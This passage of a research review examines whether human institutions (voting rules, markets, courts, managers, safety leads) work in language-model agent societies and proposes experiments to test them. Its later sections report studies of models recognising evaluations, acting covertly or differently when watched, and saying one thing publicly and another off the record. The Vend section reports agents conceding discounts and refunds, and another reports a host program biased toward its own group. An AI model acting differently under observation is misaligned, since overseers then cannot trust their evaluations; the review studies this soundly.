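Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. That explanation fits poorly with the agents' own rules, which are full of penalties. The agents may have assumed that the overseer would carry out whatever they wrote, as authorities usually do in the handbooks and statutes a model learns from. The researchers had also switched off the debate stage, in which an agent could have asked who would collect the fine, and this may have contributed.

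It is also unclear whether punishment made the search rules better. No agent spent a token on punishment in any run of the pool game, even when the rules required it. The threat may have been enough, or the agents may have followed another rule, to contribute ten tokens each round, so that there was nobody to punish. Running the game again without the punishment rule would show which. The search also had an unfair advantage because its prompt, unlike the voting agents' instructions, contained the scoring formula and stated that full contribution was best for the group.

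### Moving a good rule to the wrong game

The pool game also provides a small transplant experiment. Each round, every agent receives ten tokens and decides how many to put in the pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides it equally among the players. With six players and a multiplier of 1.5, each contributed token becomes 1.5 tokens, and the contributor gets back 0.25. A rule is useful here because each contributed token leaves the contributor 0.75 tokens worse off but the group as a whole 0.5 tokens better off.

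At a multiplier of 0.75, a contributed token shrinks to 0.75. The contributor gets back 0.125 and the group loses 0.25, so nobody should contribute, whether they care about themselves or about everyone. The researchers moved the rules the search had found at 1.5 into this game unchanged, so the rules still required every agent to contribute all ten tokens.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
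|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The imported rules fell from best to worst, although their own score barely changed. This happened because the researchers measured productivity by dividing the players' average wealth by what full contribution would earn. Full contribution earns 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5. In the second game, where the multiplier was 0.75, it earns 7.5, while players who kept all their tokens would have ten each. A rule of full contribution therefore gets about the same score in any game, however poor it makes the players.

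When the scores are converted back into tokens, average wealth per round of the game falls in all three versions. It fell from about 11.1 tokens to 5.7 under the search rules, from 8.4 to 6.6 under the voted rules, and from 7.1 to 6.3 with no rules. Two of the columns appear to improve only because the amount the scores are measured against shrank. The ranking within each row still holds, because all three versions in a row are measured against the same amount.

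As with Colombia's copy of Spain's commercial code, nobody adapted the rule to its new setting. But Colombia's courts applied their imported law poorly, whereas these agents caused damage by following their rule faithfully.

Niranjani and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that voted rules adapt better to changed incentives. At 0.75, the voted rules beat having no rules by only 0.023, a difference that would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. Agents without any constitution also did better than those with the imported one. Most of the adaptation may therefore have come from the agents' ability to respond to the game they were playing, with little help from the rules they had passed.

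### A written ban and an enforced one

Pierucci and colleagues tested their governance graph in a simulated market where two firms run by language models repeatedly decided how much of each product to make. Prices fall as output rises, so the firms can profit at their customers' expense by dividing the market between them. The researchers ran 90 markets with no rule against this, 90 with a ban written into the prompt, and 90 in which a program also looked for signs of collusion in the public results and applied penalties listed in a public document.

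Severe collusion occurred in half of the markets without a rule. The written ban did not reliably reduce it, but the enforced ban cut the share to 5.6 per cent. The program did not itself alter the firms' decisions, so the firms must have changed their behaviour in response to the penalties or to what they read about them. The experiment can't separate those two effects, and the researchers designed the system they tested.

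Sanctions did not change the main offender's behaviour in the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt, perhaps because an agent told to seek conflict has less reason to avoid a fine than a firm told to seek profit.

### The same traders in five markets

Every market needs a rule for who trades with whom, so an experiment can change that rule but not remove it. *Artificial Institutions* changed the rule and kept the traders the same. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from three trades between the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs. Four models played each version of the market in ten markets of five periods.

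| Market | How agents trade | Share of possible gain | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed prices, and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one at a time and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | Buyers name prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
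| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each name one price | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The call market did best largely because the software handled the hardest part, and agents only had to say roughly what they would pay or accept. In bargaining, random pairing explains some of the loss, since a buyer with a high value may meet a seller with a high cost. But if every agent had named its true value or cost, random pairs would have captured about 84 per cent of the possible gain on average. The rest of the loss, about 28 percentage points, came from pairs of agents who could both have profited but whose demands did not overlap.

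The side that set the price received the smaller share of the gains. Buyers received 83.7 per cent when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them. Each side apparently made generous offers so that someone would accept.

The best market also depended on the model. Google's Gemini captured all of the possible gain in the call market but only 35.2 per cent in the continuous double auction. Claude did better in the auction (81.4 per cent) than in the call market (63.8 per cent). A designer who moved the auction to Gemini agents because it had worked with Claude agents would lose more than half of the gain. These figures come from one set of values and costs, and the ranking of the five markets might change with another.

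### A manager for the shopkeeper

Companies are now experimenting with giving human job titles to agents that do real work. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

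By some measures the manager, Seymour, imposed discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop kept losing revenue in other ways. On some nights the two agents messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concluded that the manager "wasn't much help" and might have been a hindrance.

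A likely reason is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses, so a second agent's approval gave little protection against mistakes that both would make. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem, and another employee had to tell them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

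Checklists were more useful. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thought this worked partly because Claudius and Clothius had clearly separate jobs.

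The shop became profitable in most weeks, but it had no comparison group. Anthropic also introduced newer models, better tools and new prompts during that time, and staff grew tired of haggling. The judgement that checklists helped and the manager did not is therefore an informed opinion from people who watched the shop closely. Andon Labs has kept the manager role in its later businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that each has a lead agent acting as chief executive, with other agents below it for purchasing, logistics and customers. The template has survived, but it could have done so without improving the business.

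### A safety lead for the software team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about job titles. It compared single agents with teams of nine on the same software tasks. Each team had eight programmers and a project manager that divided up the work. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge 500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Even if it treated those 27 and nobody else, it would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = 1,445 dollars per patient, so the agents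 had to decide which goal to give up. In the other task they built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the safety score compared with the ordinary team, averaged over five models. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught. In the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

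| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. On the sepsis task, this closed the gap with the single agent on average. The gains ranged from 79 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, to none with Claude Opus 4.1, whose teams had lost little before the lead was added. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements gave the most reliable results across both tasks.

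Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed missed patients and tried to fix the fault. Differences in those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the news task. This is weaker evidence than the scores themselves because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random.

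The safety scores also don't show that one kind of team was better overall. Both tasks forced a trade-off, so a team that caught more sepsis cases generally spent more money. The researchers took the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital with a fixed budget might prefer a different trade-off.

### What the useful templates had in common

Catch limits, sealed-bid markets, fines, checklists and safety officers are all human templates, and each seems to have helped agents in at least one of these settings. In most of these cases, either software carried out the rule or a particular agent had a specific task and the means to do it. Claudius could look up a price before quoting it, and the safety lead could edit a faulty file. The voting agents' warnings, mentors and automatic deductions had neither software to carry them out nor an agent with the task and the means to do so.

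Enforcement was not always necessary. Agents told to contribute ten tokens did so without punishment, and the villagers in *Project Sid* paid their tax without police. Both rules specify an action that an agent can complete in one step. A ban on collusion is harder to follow because a firm must first decide whether making less of a product counts as colluding, and it stands to lose profit if it decides that it does.

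Giving an agent authority achieved little by itself. The dictator in the fishery could pass any valid law, and Seymour Cash could refuse any discount, but both still needed good judgment. Even a rule that agents understood and obeyed became harmful when the multiplier changed.

These studies used different models and tasks, so the pattern could be a coincidence. The sepsis experiment comes closest to testing it directly. In one version, programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager, which could read the team's files but not edit them. In another, all eight programmers were responsible for safety and were told to fix any problem they saw, wherever it came from. Neither version closed the gap with the single agent, so permission to act seems to have helped mainly when one particular agent was responsible for safety.

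## A set of tests for form without function in agent societies

The seven tests in the table combine existing ideas and are not an established method. They adapt methods for testing human courts, permits and licensing offices to agent societies, where researchers can restart the same world with one thing changed. Lee and colleagues call for building societies whose rules and other properties researchers can adjust separately to isolate causes. Most of the tests resemble published experiments, but those experiments used different institutions, models and worlds.

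| Change | If the institution works | If it is only a copy | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the institution | The result it exists to produce gets worse | Only the paperwork stops | Agents also lose the text describing it, which may have influenced them |
| Remove the problem it is meant to solve | Its benefit disappears, and agents may use it less | Agents use it as much as before | The new world may differ in other ways |
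| Change incentives so that the human template does harm | Agents amend or abandon it | Agents keep it and do worse | Agents may be unable to change it |
| Plant a violation or a false complaint | The guilty face consequences and the innocent do not | Both get the same treatment | The planted case may look artificial |
| Break the institution | Agents notice, then repair or replace it | Agents go on using it | Agents may lack the information or tools to repair it |
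| Replace human names with neutral labels | Results stay about the same | Agents stop using it, or lose the behaviour its name prompted | Neutral labels can have associations of their own |
| Remove the human audience | Results stay about the same | Ceremonies fade, and perhaps results too | Agents may still believe someone is watching |

The tests are more informative together. Removing an institution shows whether it matters, and also removing the problem it is supposed to solve shows whether it matters because it solves that problem.

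### A court with invented numbers

Suppose agents in a simulated town sell one another goods on credit, so a buyer can cheat by taking the goods and never paying. A researcher runs the town with and without a court, then repeats both versions in a world where cheating is impossible because the software exchanges goods and payment at the same moment. A few contracts still fail there when sellers run out of goods. The researcher measures the share of contracts honoured in each version. All the numbers in this example are invented.

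Effect = (on − off when cheating is possible) − (on − off when cheating is impossible)

Here "on" and "off" are the shares with and without the court. A court that only writes rulings might give:

(0.72 − 0.70) − (0.97 − 0.98) = 0.03

Another court holds each buyer's payment in escrow, which means that it keeps the money until it has decided who should get it. That court might give:

(0.91 − 0.70) − (0.97 − 0.98) = 0.22

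The escrow court saves about 22 contracts in every hundred, and the other saves about three, which could easily be chance.

You could not tell the two courts apart by counting their rulings. Suppose agents in each town make 1,000 contracts on which cheating is possible. Under the court that only writes rulings, 280 contracts fail, but the victims complain about only 90 because complaining rarely helps. Under the escrow court, 90 fail and the victims complain about all of them. Both courts then issue 90 rulings, perhaps in the same words.

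The second bracket in the formula removes the court's side effects that are unrelated to cheating. A court might help by reminding agents of their contracts, or hinder by taking up their time. But the subtraction works only if these side effects are about equally large in both worlds. Where cheating is impossible, only two contracts in a hundred fail without the court, so reminders can hardly help there, even if they help a lot where cheating is possible. A researcher could check for this by replacing the court with a plain reminder.

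### A market that did worse with a court

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment close to this example. Eighteen agents each produced one of three goods and earned points by consuming the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could cheat by keeping what it received and delivering nothing. The researchers ran the market for 200 rounds under eight arrangements and gradually added programmed cheats.

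One arrangement had a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The court charged one point to file a complaint and fined agents two points for an invalid one. If it found an agent guilty, it fined that agent five points and the victim received three. Another arrangement had a free mediator that prevented either side from cheating if both handed it the trade. The table shows how many points honest agents earned on average.

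| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no programmed cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 programmed cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 318 | 283 |
| Court | 206 | 189 |
| Mediator | 359 | 407 |

If we treat the first 50 rounds as the world without the problem, the court's effect under the formula is (189 − 283) − (206 − 318) = 18 points, and the mediator's is (407 − 283) − (359 − 318) = 83 points. The court's effect is positive even though honest agents earned less with it in both periods, because the gap shrank from 112 points to 94. A researcher should therefore report the plain difference alongside the formula's result.

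The calculation is rough because each arrangement was run only once. Ordinary agents could also cheat from the start, so the problem was never absent, and all the agents had more experience by the last 50 rounds.

Ng and Shen think that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints. That would explain why the court did little good, but not why agents earned a third less with the court before any programmed cheat arrived. A court that nobody uses should barely change earnings. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents, or the run may have gone badly by chance.

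Agents handed 57.8 per cent of their trades to the mediator, and no agent cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the mere option of mediation deterred cheating. If so, a count of mediated trades would understate the mediator's effect, just as a count of hearings can understate a court's.

### False complaints and a dishonest host

A researcher can test a court by planting complaints, because the researcher then knows who is guilty. If the court upholds 60 per cent of true complaints and 60 per cent of false ones, it is not telling them apart, however careful its written judgments look. The true and false complaints should use the same wording and differ only in what the town's records show, because otherwise the court might be responding to the style of the accusation.

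Hyland-Wood and colleagues produced something similar in their rebuilt version of Emergence World. They split the agents into three organisations, one of which ran the central host, a program that checked every action and judged reports of crime. No crimes occurred while the host was honest. When it cheated for its own organisation, it let that organisation's agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 false reports against innocent agents. The host therefore upheld 57 per cent of these 97 cases, a rate that might look like ordinary justice in a summary.

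The dishonest host also served as a test of whether the agents would repair a failing institution, and they did not. They kept filing reports that failed, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, though the rules allowed it. Agents would behave this way if they reported crimes to the host only out of convention, but these agents may not have worked out why their reports failed. A researcher could check by telling some of the agents plainly that the host was dishonest. If those agents still relied on it, ignorance would not explain their behaviour.

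The opposite mistake is also possible, because developers train models to fix things, and agents might repair a broken court just as they would repair any tool that returned an error. Breaking something useless, such as a decorative fountain, would show how much agents repair things they have no use for.

Agents that keep following a harmful rule are also hard to interpret. When an imported rule required agents to contribute to a pool that had begun to lose tokens, they obeyed and became poorer, but they could not amend the rule. A fairer test would let them vote on it after a few bad rounds. Even then, the test would measure whether agents notice that a rule has stopped serving its purpose, not whether the rule worked before the change.

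### The same game under other names

In the prisoner's dilemma, the names of the actions can matter more than the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* changed the wording in steps while keeping the incentives the same. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, and both answered without reasoning first. The table gives the average share of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

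| Wording | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual description | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A neutral task, with actions still called Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A neutral task, with actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated every time until the word "Cooperate" was removed. The smallest model almost always defected in the familiar game but not in the neutral versions, so its apparently shrewd play depended on recognising the game. The larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time in six new social dilemmas that the researchers generated with neutral labels.

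These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and reasoning weakened the effect. When Llama 70B reasoned step by step, it almost always defected, even under the usual description. Newer models that reason by default may depend less on names, but that needs testing.

A similar result comes from even older models. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) takes its figures from the charts of an earlier study, in which models played the same games framed as either a business meeting or a conversation between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials with the business framing and in about 296 of 300 with the friends framing.

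Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define a fair relabelling as one in which each renamed action has exactly the same payoffs as the original. They measure stability with this score:

stability = 1 − D ÷ ln 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A model that behaves identically under both descriptions scores 1, and one that switches completely scores 0. The prisoner's dilemma figures give GPT-4 a score of about 0.05 and the weaker GPT-3.5 about 0.94. GPT-3.5 scored high because it rarely cooperated under either description, not because it played better. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn that a model can also be perfectly stable because it ignores the game.

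Suppose we rename a court "Procedure 7" and its judge "Role B". If nothing changes, the court may work through its powers, or agents may never have paid it any attention. Only removing the court can separate these possibilities. If agents honour fewer contracts after the renaming, the name was part of the reason they had honoured contracts before. This is still a function, but a fragile one, because it depends on agents responding to the word.

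Renaming a role does not always change how agents behave. In a game from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew money from a shared pool. In one version, a "king" chose after three "peasants" and could take everything left in the pool. Replacing these titles with neutral labels did not change behaviour in either of the two models tested, with five runs each. The king's power came from moving last with no limit on what he could take, and the new labels left those rules in place. Similarly, a court that holds money in escrow may keep working under a new name better than one that only writes rulings.

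Neutral labels need care because models can favour a particular letter or whichever option comes first. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* found that activity inside the smallest model differed depending on whether Circle or Square came first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) addressed this by randomly choosing one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, for each trial and randomising the order of the options each round.

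Replacing role names with synonyms is a weaker test. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) included a version of a four-agent game that used similar role names but kept the stories attached to them. Such a swap can show whether the exact word matters but not whether the human template does, because "tribunal" brings to mind much the same things as "court".

### Agents that recognise an experiment

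An agent that recognises an experiment may act out the result it has read about. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit revised in September 2026, examined 576 simulations of social behaviour. The researchers gave six recent models the instructions from these simulations and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. They recognised 91 per cent of experiments on public goods and shared resources, but only 25 per cent of open-ended agent societies, a category with ten studies. A court inside a large, busy town may therefore be harder to recognise as an experiment than the same court in a bare game, but the town's other events will add noise to the results.

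One of the audit's reproductions shows how much recognition might matter. The original experiment tested a theory that groups of three settle into "balanced" patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. Agents given a full list of who liked whom reached balance 60.7 per cent of the time, and some named the theory in their reasoning. When they had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 per cent. Inferring relationships is also harder than reading a list, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

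Models can also tell tests from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, in *EvalDetectBench*. Given a random transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

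Both studies asked the models directly, which may prompt suspicion that would not have arisen during the task. Recognising a test also does not always change behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results: in one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, while in another it had at most a small effect on answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

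For the court, a researcher could show the town's instructions to fresh copies of the model and ask what the experiment is about. If most copies guess courts, the researcher can disguise the experiment further and see whether the effect remains 0.22.

Removing the audience is also difficult, because the researcher still has to watch and can change only what agents believe about who is watching. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), groups of agents held 100 debates under five descriptions of who was observing them. The variety of their vocabulary changed by 24 to 25 per cent when they were told they were being monitored, by 22 per cent when told the monitor was an automated AI, and by 18 per cent when told of a passive audience. Telling agents that no people are present may therefore have little effect if they still expect an automated monitor.

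*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared what agents said publicly and off the record when they had the same information. Under social pressure, an agent often shifted its public statements towards the view of someone whose opinion had consequences for it, but gave a different account off the record. These studies measured only what agents said. If a court wrote shorter judgments when it had no readers, but agents honoured just as many contracts, the audience would have affected the court's writing without changing whether agents kept their contracts.

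### What a careful test can still miss

The court's results should be broken down by buyers and sellers, because an average can hide who benefits. In *Artificial Institutions*, buyers received either most of the gains or a small share of them, depending on which side posted prices. An institution also may not serve whoever holds power in it. In Borah's game with GPT-4o mini, four equal agents earned an average of 258 dollars each over 12 rounds. When one agent was king, the pool collapsed in the first round and all four together earned 42 dollars, so the king did far worse than an ordinary member of the equal group.

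A court that enforces nothing may still have a ceremonial function, as some cargo movements did for their members. For instance, it might help strangers agree on what a contract means. The researcher can measure such effects too, but should name the extra outcomes in advance. With 20 independent outcomes and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a court that has no effect still has a 64 per cent chance of appearing to affect at least one.

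Agents may need many disputes to learn what a court does, and they may keep the habits they learned from it after it closes. A researcher should therefore test both a town that has lost its court and one that never had one. The end of a run can also be misleading. In the pilot by Downes and colleagues, the restraint of Claude agents without a reserve looked settled halfway through the game, but in the final period, with no future to protect, they took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average.

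Most of the published experiments have too few runs to detect a small effect. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, three runs of the same town without enforcement had between 0 and 33 crimes. In Ng and Shen's market, honest agents earned 14 per cent more when the programmed cheats were replaced with agents told to sabotage the market. Ng and Shen attribute this to the extra trading that the saboteurs brought, but they ran this version only once, so the increase could be due to chance.

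Counting agents instead of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because agents in the same town influence one another. Suppose the share of contracts honoured varies between identical towns with a standard deviation of 0.10. With n runs of each of the four versions, the standard error of the court's effect is:

0.10 × √(4 ÷ n) = 0.20 ÷ √n

With five runs of each version, the standard error is about 0.09, which is just small enough to suggest that an effect of 0.22 is real. The researcher would need about 270 runs of each version to distinguish an effect of 0.03 from zero with similar confidence.

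An institution can also pass a test because of another part of the experiment, such as the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* reproduced a simulation of fake news in which the prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. Without that line, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. A line telling residents to respect the law could likewise account for much of a court's success, so the researcher should remove it and rerun the town simulation.

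Or the court may work only because the residents already cooperate. Downes and colleagues argue that agents that cooperate out of habits learned from text may not adapt to a new kind of cheating. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the larger models always cooperated with one another, but when any of them played against Llama 8B, which defected, both sides soon defected nearly every time. Adding an agent like Llama 8B to the town, with and without the court, would show whether the court can protect cooperation when one resident defects.
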